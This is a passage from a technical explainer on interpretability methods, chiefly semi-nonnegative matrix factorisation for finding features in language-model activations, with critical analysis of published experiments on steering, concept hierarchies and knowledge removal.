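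Each group of neurons S has a coefficient c_S, which measures how closely the product of those neurons follows the output. If the output f is +1 when two neurons agree and −1 when they differ, then f = x₁x₂. The pair has a coefficient of 1, and each neuron has a coefficient of 0 because it doesn't predict the output alone. Because n neurons form 2^n groups, the method searches for the largest coefficients rather than computing all of them. It also leaves out neurons that duplicate others on the inputs that occur.

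The main test with a known answer used a function of four variables, each +1 or −1. The function equals 1 if the third and fourth variables are both +1, or if the four values never rise or never fall from first to last. The largest coefficient, 5/8, belongs to the pair of the third and fourth variables. Three other pairs have coefficients of size 3/8, and the remaining 12 coefficients have size 1/8. The probability that flipping a variable changes the output is the sum of the squares of the coefficients that involve it. This probability is 5/8 for the third and fourth variables and 3/8 for the first and second.

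Reing and colleagues built one network by hand to compute this function and trained another. They estimated each variable's importance with their own method and with eight standard methods that score individual inputs, then measured how far each method's estimates were from a reference standard, with 0 as a perfect match. Their method scored 0 on both networks, while the others scored 0.08 to 0.19 on the handmade network and 0.03 to 0.11 on the trained one. When they added a fifth variable that never changed, the other methods' errors rose to between 0.17 and 0.48, while their own method's error stayed at 0. With 96 random variables added to the original four, their method's error was 0.04 from 1,000 samples and 0.19 from 50. The comparison favours their method because the reference standard is the quantity that the Fourier coefficients measure, while the other methods were designed to measure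 different things.

Activation spectroscopy can detect a joint effect that single ablations miss, but it starts from neurons and gives no feature directions. It also discards the strength of each activation, so a feature in the toy model gives the same pattern of signs whether its value is 0.5 or 1. Reing and colleagues found that every pattern of signs in their experiments corresponded to only one activation vector, but they are unsure how often this holds in other networks.

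## How does semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation find features?

Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF) looks for directions that can be combined, using only nonnegative coefficients, to reconstruct a layer's activations. Unlike spectral analysis, it assumes that a feature is either absent or present to some degree. This assumption narrows down the possible sets of features but rarely leaves only one, so researchers usually need to add a sparsity constraint.

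### What the two matrices mean

Run a network on T inputs and record the activations of m neurons in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each input. SNMF approximates A as a product:

A ≈ ZY

Z is an m × k matrix, and Y is a k × T matrix with no negative entries. The experimenter chooses k, the number of features to look for. The method then searches for the Z and Y that minimise the sum of the squared entries of A − ZY.

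Each column of Z is a candidate feature direction, a pattern of activity across the neurons. The matching row of Y shows how strongly that feature is present in each input, so a researcher can label the feature by reading the inputs with the largest entries. Each column of Y lists the amounts of all k features in one input. For a French recipe, the column might have 0.9 for a French feature, 0.7 for a cooking feature and 0 for everything else.

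The 2022 toy model produces activations of this form. Its hidden vector is h = Wx, and the feature values in x are never negative. Over many inputs this gives A = WX, so SNMF would ideally recover W and X from A.

Y has no negative entries because "−0.5 French" has no clear meaning. Negative coefficients would also let features cancel each other, so a feature could appear on an input only to correct the errors of other features. With this constraint, a property with two meaningful directions, such as hot and cold, needs two features.

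Z may have negative entries because a feature can lower some neurons while raising others. Superposition often requires negative entries, because directions without them are never more than 90° apart and so can't form opposite pairs or a pentagon.

In a layer with a ReLU, the sum is only an approximation. For example, separate contributions from f₁ and f₂ can't reproduce the neuron ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1), so SNMF needs a third feature for "f₁ and f₂".

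### From faces to activations

The older method, nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF), allows no negative entries in A, Z or Y. It became widely known through a 1999 experiment on photographs of faces. PCA described each face by adding and subtracting images of whole faces, while NMF, which could only add, found parts such as mouths and noses. *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Lee and Seung, 2000) analysed two simple update rules for NMF, one of which minimises squared error.

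*Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008; final version 2010) extends nonnegative matrix factorisation to data with negative entries. It starts from k-means clustering, which assigns each data point to one of k clusters and represents it by that cluster's average. When k-means is written as a factorisation, Z contains the cluster averages, and each column of Y has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Allowing any nonnegative numbers in Y turns k-means into SNMF. For example, k-means assigns a French recipe to either a French cluster or a cooking cluster, while SNMF can represent it using both.

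Shafran, Geiger and Geva applied SNMF to the neurons of language models in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025). They chose it because NMF tends to find additive parts and activations in these models often include both positive and negative values.

### The algorithm

Shafran and colleagues alternate between improving Z and improving Y:

1. Fill Y with random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and Z with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
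2. Hold Y fixed and replace Z with Z ← A Y^T (Y Y^T + λI)^(−1).
3. In each column of Z, keep the 1 per cent of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
4. Hold Z fixed and update Y with the formula below.
5. Rescale each feature's row of Y to length 1, and its column of Z to compensate. Repeat from step 2 until the error stops falling.

Step 1 follows the paper's appendix. The main text swaps the two distributions, which must be a mistake because a normal distribution would give Y negative entries. Step 5 must rescale the rows of Y, although the appendix says columns. Each feature has one row of Y and one column of Z, so doubling one and halving the other leaves ZY unchanged.

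Step 2 is ordinary least squares. With Y fixed and no sign restriction on Z, a single formula gives the best Z. The small constant λ keeps the calculation stable when two rows of Y are nearly identical.

Step 4 is harder because Y must stay nonnegative. The update, which comes from Ding and colleagues, multiplies each entry of Y by a correction:

Y ← Y ⊙ √( ([Z^T A]₊ + [Z^T Z]₋ Y) / ([Z^T A]₋ + [Z^T Z]₊ Y) )

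The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, and the division and square root also work entry by entry. [X]₊ keeps the positive entries of X and sets the others to zero, while [X]₋ keeps the absolute values of the negative entries and sets the others to zero. Z^T A measures how well each candidate direction matches each input, and Z^T Z is the Gram matrix of the candidates. When increasing a coefficient would lower the error, the numerator exceeds the denominator and the coefficient grows. It shrinks when increasing it would raise the error. Each coefficient is multiplied by a factor that is never negative, so a coefficient that starts positive can't become negative.

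Suppose Z has the columns (1, −1) and (1, 1), the input is (2, 0), and both coefficients start at 0.5. Each direction has a dot product of 2 with the input and 2 with itself, and the two directions are perpendicular. The first update therefore multiplies both coefficients by a correction of √(2/(2 × 0.5)) = 1.41, raising them to 0.71. The next two updates raise both to 0.84 and then 0.92, approaching the correct value of 1.

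The Gram matrix in the formula lets the method account for overlap. In the pentagon, when only feature 1 is active with value 1, a dot product gives a false reading of 0.31 for each neighbouring feature. SNMF can set the neighbours' coefficients to 0 because feature 1 already accounts for the whole input.

Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, point out that a coefficient that reaches zero under multiplicative updates stays there, even if a later change in Z makes it useful again. Ding and colleagues reduce this risk by starting from k-means and adding 0.2 to every coefficient.

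Ding and colleagues prove that neither of their updates can raise the error. The proof does not cover step 3, which can raise it by deleting entries from the least-squares solution. On the language model Llama 3.1 8B, Shafran and colleagues' version took an average of 3,325 rounds to converge from a random start and 1,484 from a k-means start.

### Three inputs, two exact answers

A perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features. Suppose two neurons produce the activations (1, −1), (2, 2) and (2, 0) on three inputs. Two different pairs of features rebuild all three exactly:

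| Input | Amounts of (1, −1) and (1, 1) | Amounts of (1, −2) and (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1 and 0 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| (2, 2) | 0 and 2 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| (2, 0) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

For the first input in the last column, 0.75 × (1, −2) + 0.25 × (1, 2) = (1, −1). Both answers have zero error and no negative coefficients, so SNMF alone provides no basis for choosing between them.

Nonnegative combinations of two directions fill the wedge between them. Infinitely many pairs form a wedge that contains all three inputs, and each of these pairs gives an exact factorisation. The pair (1, −1) and (1, 1) forms the narrowest such wedge, with an input along each edge.

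A preference for sparse coefficients selects this pair because it uses four nonzero coefficients, while the wider pair uses six. Penalising the total size of the coefficients selects the same pair if all directions have length 1, since the totals are then about 7.1 and 11.2. The narrowest wedge is correct only if each feature sometimes occurs without the other. If every input contained both features, their true directions would lie outside the narrowest wedge, and the preference for sparsity would select the wrong pair.

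The general problem is easy to state in algebra. For any invertible matrix Q,

ZY = (ZQ)(Q^(−1)Y)

so ZQ and Q^(−1)Y fit the data exactly as well as Z and Y. De Handschutter, Gillis and Siebert (2020), in *Deep Matrix Factorizations*, use this argument to show why factorisations need constraints. SNMF excludes every Q that makes a coefficient negative, but many others usually remain. Some only reorder or rescale the features, which is harmless. In the example, Q changes the features themselves, and each new coefficient is three quarters of one old coefficient plus a quarter of the other.

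Nonnegativity doesn't reliably make the coefficients sparse. Ding and colleagues found that between 82 and 99.9 per cent of SNMF coefficients were nonzero on seven datasets. The 1 per cent rule makes Z sparse, not Y, so it doesn't directly address this. It reflects a different assumption, that each feature uses few neurons.

In the three-input example, the rule would not help choose between the pairs, because neither has a zero in Z. Allowing only one nonzero entry per column would rule out both pairs, and an exact answer would then need three columns along the neuron axes: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Pruning Z is therefore reasonable when small groups of neurons carry the features, but it can hide features that are spread over a whole layer.

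### Why low error proves little in superposition

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, SNMF can find them all only if k is greater than m. But a perfect reconstruction then exists whatever the true features are.

The simplest one has k = 2m and uses

Z = [I, −I]

which contains one column for each neuron and one for its negative. The top half of Y holds the positive activations, and the bottom half the sizes of the negative ones. This rebuilds any A exactly but only restates the activations. If the layer ends in a ReLU, no activation is negative, so Z = I and Y = A already give zero error at k = m.

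Gillis and Kumar prove that m + 1 columns are enough for any A. One way is to use one column for each neuron and a last column equal to minus the sum of the others. The columns then add up to zero, so we can raise every coefficient of an input by the same amount, until none is negative, without changing the result. With two neurons, the columns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the input (1, −1) has coefficients 1, −1 and 0. Adding 1 to each gives 2, 0 and 1, which produce the same input.

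The pentagon shows the consequence. Suppose exactly one of its five features is on at a time, each equally often. Three sets of directions all rebuild the activations perfectly:

| Directions in Z | k | Error | Average nonzero coefficients per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Both axes and their negatives | 4 | 0 | 1.8 |
| The true pentagon | 5 | 0 | 1 |

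Once k is large enough to capture superposition, sparsity has to identify the features. Only sparsity in the coefficients favours the true features, because each input needs just one coefficient when those features are used. Limiting the nonzero entries in Z still permits the trivial answer [I, −I], whose columns have one nonzero entry each, the fewest a useful column can have. In a layer of two neurons, allowing only one nonzero entry per column would force this answer and exclude the pentagon.

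Even with the correct Z, it is not always possible to tell which features were on. In the pentagon, turning on features 1 and 3 together at value 1 gives the same vector as turning on feature 2 alone at about 0.62. The sparsest explanation is feature 2, which is wrong if features 1 and 3 were on. No method could distinguish the two cases from that vector alone. Such errors are rare if the features are sparse.

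Shafran and colleagues used SNMF to look for 100 to 400 features in layers with thousands of neurons, using 200 sentences about 20 concepts. That is too few features for [I, −I] or the smaller solutions of the same kind. The 1 per cent rule also limits how much the features can share neurons. On average, each neuron belongs to at most one feature when there are 100 features, and at most four when there are 400. Under these conditions, the method can find polysemantic neurons, but it can't show that the layer represents more features than it has neurons.

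### Exact answers and local optima

Gillis and Kumar show that if A has rank r, exact reconstruction needs either r or r + 1 columns. It needs r if all the nonzero activation vectors lie strictly on one side of some line through the origin, or of its equivalent in higher dimensions, and r + 1 otherwise. The three inputs in the example all have a positive first coordinate, so two columns were enough. The arrows of the pentagon surround the origin, so they need three. A computer can find such an exact factorisation efficiently.

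Finding the best approximation with a smaller k is much harder. Gillis and Kumar prove that the problem is NP-hard even for k = 1, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Occasionally, no best approximation exists. This happens with the inputs (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). With the directions (1, δ) and (−1, δ), the error approaches zero as δ shrinks, but the weight on each direction for the third input is 1/(2δ), which grows without limit. At δ = 0, no combination of the directions produces the third input.

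This difficulty doesn't usually arise for data without negative entries, such as the activations of a ReLU layer. Gillis and Kumar show that the k largest components of the data's singular value decomposition can then be converted into an SNMF with the same error. This works whenever any two inputs are connected by a chain of inputs in which each shares an active neuron with the next. No factorisation with k columns can have a lower error, so they question whether plain SNMF adds anything for such data. The converted coefficients are usually dense, with about one zero in each row of Y, and they suggest requiring sparsity to make the method more useful. An experimenter who applies SNMF to a ReLU layer without requiring sparsity therefore has little reason to prefer its directions to any others that span the same space.

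The alternating algorithm may also stop at a local optimum, where no small change lowers the error but a better answer exists elsewhere. Gillis and Kumar tested their own alternating algorithm on random matrices for which they could calculate the lowest possible error. On matrices with 80 columns, the average error after 100 rounds was 5.5 per cent above the minimum when the algorithm started randomly and 1.9 per cent above it when it started from k-means. Some of the remaining error may be due to stopping after 100 rounds.

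For interpretability, it matters whether different runs find the same features. Shafran and colleagues initialised the factorisation with random numbers, k-means or singular value decomposition, and the resulting features had similar average scores in their tests. Different sets of features could have similar averages, so an experimenter should match the columns of Z between runs, for example by cosine similarity, and distrust any that appear in only one run.

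### Choosing k

A common way to choose k is to plot the error against it and look for the point where the curve flattens. When features are in superposition, this point reflects the number of dimensions, not the number of features. For the pentagon, the best possible error reaches zero at k = 3 and stays there, so the curve doesn't show that there are five features. If k is below the true number of features, SNMF has to leave some out or merge them, and if k is too large, it can split a feature or fit noise.

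The number of distinct inputs also limits k. If k equals T, SNMF can set Z = A and Y = I, which gives every input its own feature. This is the same kind of lookup table that parameter decomposition had to exclude. Repeating the same sentences doesn't raise this limit.

Shafran and colleagues tried k = 100, 200, 300 and 400. Larger values generally gave features that responded more selectively to their concepts, but results got worse in one layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. They suggest that k may have exceeded the number of meaningful concepts in that layer. They also treat k as a way to control how specific the features are. Factorising Z again with a smaller k merged features for individual weekdays into a broader one for days of the week. On this view, several values of k can be useful for the same layer, although a toy model with independent features has only one correct value.

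In a toy model, an experimenter can set k to the true number of features, which gives the method its best chance but also supplies part of the answer. It is fairer to try several values of k without using the true features, then check which columns recur and how sparse their coefficients are. The share of entries kept in Z also needs adjusting. Shafran and colleagues raised it from 1 to 5 per cent for the narrower layers of GPT-2. In a layer of six neurons, even a single entry is 17 per cent of the total.

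### What each method constrains

PCA, k-means, NMF and SNMF all approximate A by a product ZY and measure the squared error. They differ in what they allow in the two matrices. Sparse autoencoders fit the same scheme, with the dictionary of directions as Z and the activities of the units as Y:

| Method | Feature directions (Z) | Coefficients (Y) | Can k exceed m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Perpendicular, any sign | Any sign | No |
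| k-means | Any sign | A single 1 per input | Yes |
| NMF | No negative entries | No negative entries | Yes |
| Plain SNMF | Any sign | No negative entries | Yes |
| SNMF with pruning | Any sign, few neurons each | No negative entries | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | Any sign | Usually no negative entries, few nonzero | Yes |

PCA usually has a unique answer, but only because its directions must be perpendicular, which rules out superposition. NMF can't represent negative activations, and adding a constant to make all the data positive is a poor solution. On a dataset with two classes, Ding and colleagues found that this shift lowered SNMF's clustering accuracy from 59 to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

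Sparse autoencoders come from a separate tradition, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces to decades of research on sparse coding and dictionary learning. Sparse autoencoders directly limit the number of active features on each input. Those that Shafran and colleagues trained for comparison either kept only the 3, 5 or 10 most active units or were penalised for total activity. A rule that prunes only Z does not in general exclude the triangle or [I, −I]. In the pentagon, a limit of one active unit would exclude both, because neither can rebuild all five directions with one coefficient each.

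SNMF and autoencoders also calculate coefficients differently. An autoencoder learns a fixed encoder together with its dictionary, so it can process a new input immediately. SNMF instead fits each input's coefficients by repeated updates. This can resolve overlaps that a single pass through a simple encoder may miss, but each new input needs another round of fitting. To put the two methods on a comparable scale, Shafran and colleagues measured each feature's response to new text by the cosine similarity between the text's activations and the feature's direction. For SNMF, this score can include interference that fitted coefficients would have removed.

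## How well has semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation done in tests?

Nearly all the evidence on SNMF comes from language models, whose true features nobody knows. Researchers have therefore tested whether SNMF's features match recognisable concepts, and whether amplifying a feature changes the model's text in the expected way. In these tests SNMF did about as well as sparse autoencoders, or better. There seems to be no published test of whether SNMF recovers known features from activations.

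### Detecting a concept

Shafran and colleagues picked their 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features in language models, and had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini write the 200 sentences about them. They factorised neuron activations from several layers of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

To label a feature, they showed GPT-4o-mini the inputs with the largest coefficients and asked it to describe the pattern. The same model then wrote five new sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. For each sentence, the researchers took the highest cosine similarity between the feature's direction and the activations at any word. The detection score is

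S = log(ā_activating / ā_neutral)

where each ā is an average over five sentences. A feature that responds equally to both kinds of sentence scores 0. More than 75 per cent of the SNMF features scored above 0 across the layers and models. In Llama, the average was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12 and 0.48 in the last. If the logarithm is natural, these correspond to similarities about 20, 2.2 and 1.6 times as high on the fitting sentences as on the neutral ones. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the first layer is easier because attention has mixed in less information from other words by that point.

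The score does not reflect the absolute strength of a match, so similarities of 0.10 and 0.01 give the same result as 0.50 and 0.05. The baselines were also all autoencoders and included no random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that people see a pattern in the top sentences for a random direction as often as for a neuron, so a random direction might also get a plausible description and a positive score. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a related problem. Without results for random directions and for an untrained network, it is hard to say how much of the 75 per cent reflects features that the model learned.

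### Steering the model's text

To test whether a feature affects what the model writes, Shafran and colleagues gave each model the opening words "I think that" and amplified one feature while the model continued the text. They tried seven strengths, set by the KL divergence between the model's original and altered predictions. They also tried both signs, because some features suppress their concept. The model wrote eight continuations for each of the 14 combinations of strength and sign, which gave 112 continuations per feature.

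GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept (c) and from 0 to 2 for fluency (f). The researchers combined the two ratings as a harmonic mean, 2cf/(c + f), so fluent text that doesn't express the concept at all scores 0. They then kept each feature's best setting.

The researchers compared 100 SNMF features per layer with three alternatives. The first was a random sample of 100 features from Llama Scope or Gemma Scope, two large public collections of sparse autoencoders. The second was a set of small autoencoders with 100 units, trained on the same 200 sentences as SNMF. The third was difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on 72 neutral sentences from the average on 72 sentences about a concept. This method is supervised because someone has to name the concept in advance.

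SNMF scored higher than both kinds of autoencoder in every layer they tested, and often matched or beat difference-in-means. Its average scores in Llama were still low:

| Layer of Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 8 | 16 | 23 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and fluency (maximum 2) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

For example, perfect fluency with a concept rating of 0.25 would give a combined score of 0.44. Early layers had relatively high concept ratings but poor fluency, because every later layer then processes the altered activations.

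Shafran and colleagues attribute SNMF's advantage over difference-in-means to irrelevant content in the example sentences. If many of the sentences chosen for "French" are also about food, the difference also contains a cooking direction, whereas SNMF can give cooking a separate feature. They expect the problem to be worst in early layers, where activations still depend heavily on the particular word, so their average carries little information about the concept.

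They also varied the share of neurons each feature keeps. Steering worked better at 1 per cent than at 5 or 10 per cent in all five layers of Llama. They call 1 per cent the best setting for detection too, but their figures show higher detection scores at 10 per cent in four of six layers. The differences are small compared with the variation between features. Small groups of neurons may therefore be better for steering, but the detection results don't show that features are confined to such groups.

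### How fair was the comparison?

The small autoencoders are the natural comparison for SNMF because they had the same data and the same number of features. But 200 sentences is very little data for a method that learns an encoder as well as a dictionary. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 autoencoders and chose among 2,520 saved versions, but weak sparsity penalties still produced features that were active too often, while strong ones left many units that never activated. The result shows that SNMF works better than small autoencoders on a tiny dataset, but doesn't establish that it would with more data.

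The public autoencoders had far more training data, but other differences put them at a disadvantage. SNMF learned from sentences by GPT-4o-mini, which also wrote the test sentences, while the public autoencoders learned from much more varied text. The public autoencoders' labels came from Neuronpedia, while SNMF's came from its own coefficient matrix. Shafran and colleagues say that SNMF's detection scores may be higher because this matrix links features to their inputs. Some of SNMF's advantage may therefore come from its feature descriptions rather than its directions.

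In later layers, the researchers used a different kind of label in the steering test, and used it for all the methods. They applied the model's output weights directly to each feature and described the feature by the words whose scores it raised or lowered most. They then tested whether amplifying the feature produced text that fitted this description. Some agreement is almost guaranteed, because the label comes from the feature's effect on the output. Labelling features this way treats the methods alike, but makes a high score weaker evidence that the model uses the feature.

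The ratings depend on one language model, whose judgments had a rank correlation of 0.8 with human ones on 50 examples. With so few examples, the underlying correlation could plausibly be from about 0.67 to 0.88. That is enough to detect a large difference between methods, but may not be enough for small differences between layers. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that the results may also depend on how they worded the judge's instructions.

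A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, enough for all 400 directions to be orthogonal, so even if the factorisation beat the autoencoders in a fair test, that would not settle whether the features are in superposition.

### Neurons shared by the days of the week

The most detailed evidence of shared neurons concerns the days of the week. Shafran and colleagues had a language model write 200 sentences about weekdays, months and other units of time. They factorised the activations, marked the strongest neurons in each feature and counted how many each pair of features shared. The seven weekday features shared a core group of neurons. Saturday and Sunday shared additional neurons, as did Monday to Friday. Features chosen at random had little overlap with any of the weekday features.

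The researchers then amplified groups of neurons in GPT-2 Large while it read "I think that", and measured the change in the logit of each weekday. Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next word. Amplifying the shared core raised all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to one day had a different effect:

| Exclusive neurons amplified | Change for that day | Change for the other six |
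|---|---|---|
| Monday | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

Each group of neurons raised its own day most, and 40 of the 42 effects on other days were negative. The two exceptions were small, with Thursday's neurons raising Wednesday by 0.6 and Saturday's raising Sunday by 0.7. Tuesday's neurons worked mainly by lowering the other days. They raised Tuesday by 0.5 and lowered Wednesday by 2.2, which multiplied the probability of Tuesday relative to Wednesday by about 15.

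This is stronger evidence than the steering scores, because it involves a specific prediction for each group of neurons and doesn't require a judge. It would be even stronger if the table included words other than weekdays. If the core neurons also raised "March" or "tomorrow" by 5, they would represent time in general rather than days of the week.

The days share neurons as related features, not as unrelated ones competing for space. They have similar meanings and appear in similar sentences, so they may overlap for the same reason that related words formed clusters in the toy model of Prieto and colleagues. The core neurons could also be described as representing a single feature, "day of the week", and the exclusive neurons as representing seven more. The core neurons would then not be polysemantic. SNMF is useful here because it finds both groups of neurons.

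### Merging narrow features into broad ones

Shafran and colleagues merged the weekday features in GPT-2 Small by repeated factorisation, going from 400 features to 200, 100 and 50. One intermediate feature responded to Saturday, Sunday and the word "weekend". Examples like this are easy to pick by hand, so the researchers also ran a systematic test on the two larger models.

They took 50 random nouns, looked up parts and members of each in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and had a language model write sentences about them, 873 in all. A tyre, for instance, is part of a car. They factorised the activations into 500 features and those into 200 broader ones. A narrow feature counted as the child of a broad one if it supplied at least 2.5 per cent of the broad feature's total weight. They then amplified each feature separately and recorded which words it promoted. Coverage is the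 share of the children's top ten words that also appear among the parent's top 50:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Parents tested | 93 | 67 |
| Coverage of the actual children | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Coverage of randomly chosen features | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Shafran and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the hierarchy is in the activations and is not an artefact of the factorisation. The random baseline is too weak to support that conclusion. In the least-squares step, each broad feature is a weighted sum of narrow ones, and a sum usually promotes many of the words that its parts promote, even if the parts are unrelated. Adding a feature for tyres to one for violins, for example, would give a direction that promotes words for both. A better baseline would add up randomly chosen features and measure how well each sum covers the words its parts promote.

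Sibling features also shared almost none of their top words. They scored 0.99 on a scale where 1 means no overlap, and random features scored 1.00. Shafran and colleagues interpret this as specialisation, which is possible, but siblings are nearly as different as unrelated features by this measure. The test shows that merged features keep some of the effects of their parts. The weekday experiment is better evidence that the model itself has a broad feature, because the shared neurons in that experiment had an effect of their own.

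### Follow-up work in 2026

No one seems to have independently replicated these results so far. The main follow-up comes from the same group and tests whether SNMF features can be used to remove knowledge from a model. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) tried to erase 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter and the Second World War, from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their SNMF method finds each concept's features in the neuron activations and projects the directions of those features out of the weights.

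They compared it with two established methods. RMU trains the model to turn its representations of the concept into random vectors, and CRISP trains it to suppress related features from a sparse autoencoder. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions with four options, where guessing scores 25 per cent. Low accuracy on the concept and high accuracy on similar topics are best:

| Method | Gemma: concept | Gemma: similar topics | Llama: concept | Llama: similar topics |
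|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNMF | 43.7 | 69.9 | 43.8 | 75.1 |
| RMU | 43.4 | 72.4 | 22.8 | 78.0 |
| CRISP | 32.9 | 70.9 | 36.9 | 76.6 |

SNMF removed less of the target knowledge than CRISP in both models and much less than RMU in Llama, while doing slightly more damage to knowledge of similar topics. On open-ended questions, it again removed less than either method but preserved more knowledge of similar topics. Although SNMF succeeded at steering, it had no clear advantage at erasing knowledge.

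Suslik and colleagues improved the results by also removing features of the concept from the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent each word when it enters the network. The combined method lowered Llama's accuracy on the concept to 29.1 per cent. After retraining on a few paragraphs about the concept, accuracy rose only to 35 per cent, compared with 70 to 76 per cent for earlier methods. The embedding step also made RMU and CRISP more robust, so SNMF accounts for only part of the improvement.

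For the embeddings, the researchers used a different factorisation, which allows negative coefficients but keeps only the largest 1 per cent for each feature. The limit therefore applies to Y, where the pentagon example needed it, and not to Z.

It is also unclear whether SNMF scales. Shafran and colleagues left larger values of k to later work because they would need more engineering, and suggested projected gradient descent as a possible replacement for the multiplicative updates. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) scaled up to 32,000 components and 100 million activations, but with a different method, in which each component was a region of activation space with its own centre and ten directions of variation. That method's success doesn't show that SNMF would work at that size. Barez and colleagues, whose survey Shafran and Geva co-wrote, describe SNMF as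 competitive with sparse autoencoders in small evaluations and say that large comparisons are still limited.

### The missing test with known features

SNMF has had one notable use on a small network. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) studied the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons that also served as a test for parameter decomposition. They found that its training targets contained an unintended mixture of other inputs, described by a matrix M. They factorised M with SNMF and used the nonnegative factor as the network's incoming weights. Over a range of mixing strengths, the resulting network had a lower error than one that computes 50 functions perfectly and ignores the rest. It did not match the trained network, whose weights were also sparser. This work tested an explanation of the weights, not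 whether SNMF can recover features from activations.

Sparse autoencoders had a test of that kind as early as 2022, in an interim report from Conjecture, an AI company in London. The researchers drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions and added them up in sparse combinations, with five features active on average. The values lay between 0 and 1, some features were more common than others, and their occurrences were correlated. An autoencoder then had to reconstruct the resulting vectors, with a penalty on the total activity of its units. The researchers matched each true direction w_i to the closest learned direction z_j, as in the later tests of parameter decomposition, and averaged the cosine similarities. They called the result the mean max cosine similarity:

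MMCS = (1/n) Σ_i max_j cos(w_i, z_j)

A random dictionary of the same size would score about 0.2.

To the researchers' surprise, the autoencoders recovered the features almost completely when the penalty was within a wide range, from about 0.03 to 0.3. If the penalty was too low, an autoencoder could reconstruct the data well but still have the wrong features. Dictionaries up to eight times too large also worked, but needed a higher penalty. However, false features don't lower the score, and a large dictionary could contain thousands of them.

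Conjecture also looked for signs of success that could be checked without knowing the true features. One was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, which the researchers thought unlikely unless the dictionaries had found the true features. Another was the point at which units that never activate begin to appear. The results on a small language model looked different enough from those on synthetic data that the researchers called for further experiments before drawing conclusions.

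The same data would be a demanding test for SNMF. The feature values are never negative, so the method's main assumption holds. There are exactly twice as many features as dimensions, so the trivial answer Z = [I, −I] has the right number of columns and reconstructs the data perfectly. That answer would have an MMCS of only about 0.2, no better than chance, so it would be easy to detect.

Pruning Z would almost certainly fail on this data. The true directions are spread over all 256 coordinates, and keeping 1 per cent of them leaves only two or three entries. The best possible three-entry approximation of a random direction keeps its three largest entries, and its cosine similarity with the original is only about 0.3. Keeping 5 per cent of the entries raises the best possible similarity to about 0.53. A fair test would therefore include synthetic data with features in small groups of neurons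 as well as data with features spread across the layer. It should also compare pruning Z with pruning Y.

Later tests of autoencoders show why one good result for SNMF would not be enough. Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark with 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, and an experiment in which autoencoders explained 71 per cent of the variance but matched only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) studies autoencoders with the wrong number of active units per input. In a test with 50 features in 40 dimensions, the learned directions overlapped least when the number of active units was close to the correct one. An experimenter could try measuring this overlap in SNMF without knowing the true features.

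Some features may not be single directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, and finds that autoencoders capture them well only at intermediate levels of sparsity. Earlier research had found that GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a circle. SNMF divided the days into seven features with a common core. A test on a synthetic circle would show whether SNMF divides any circle this way or whether the seven days are separate features in the model.

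## What does each method find in a six-neuron network whose working is known?

The 2026 post *Computation in superposition two handcrafted models* describes two networks with handwritten weights that recognise famous athletes by name. It doesn't apply the four methods to them, so the results below are calculated from the two designs, not taken from published experiments. Readers can check them by hand.

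### Two ways to recognise a name

The task has eight first names and eight last names, each with its own on/off input. One first name and one last name are on at a time, which gives 64 pairs. Eight pairs name famous people, such as Babe Ruth, Peyton Manning and Michael Jordan. The other 56 are false pairs, such as Peyton Ruth. The network should give a positive score only to the famous pairs.

The additive network has six neurons and gives each person a 3-bit code, which applies to both the first and the last name. Babe Ruth is 111, Peyton Manning is 101 and Michael Jordan is 000. Neurons 1 to 3 check for a 1 in the first, second and third bits, and neurons 4 to 6 check for a 0 in the same bits. Each neuron computes

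ReLU(a + b − 1)

where a is 1 if the first name has the right bit, and b is 1 if the last name does. The neuron therefore outputs 1 only if both names have the bit. The score is the sum of the six neurons minus 2.5.

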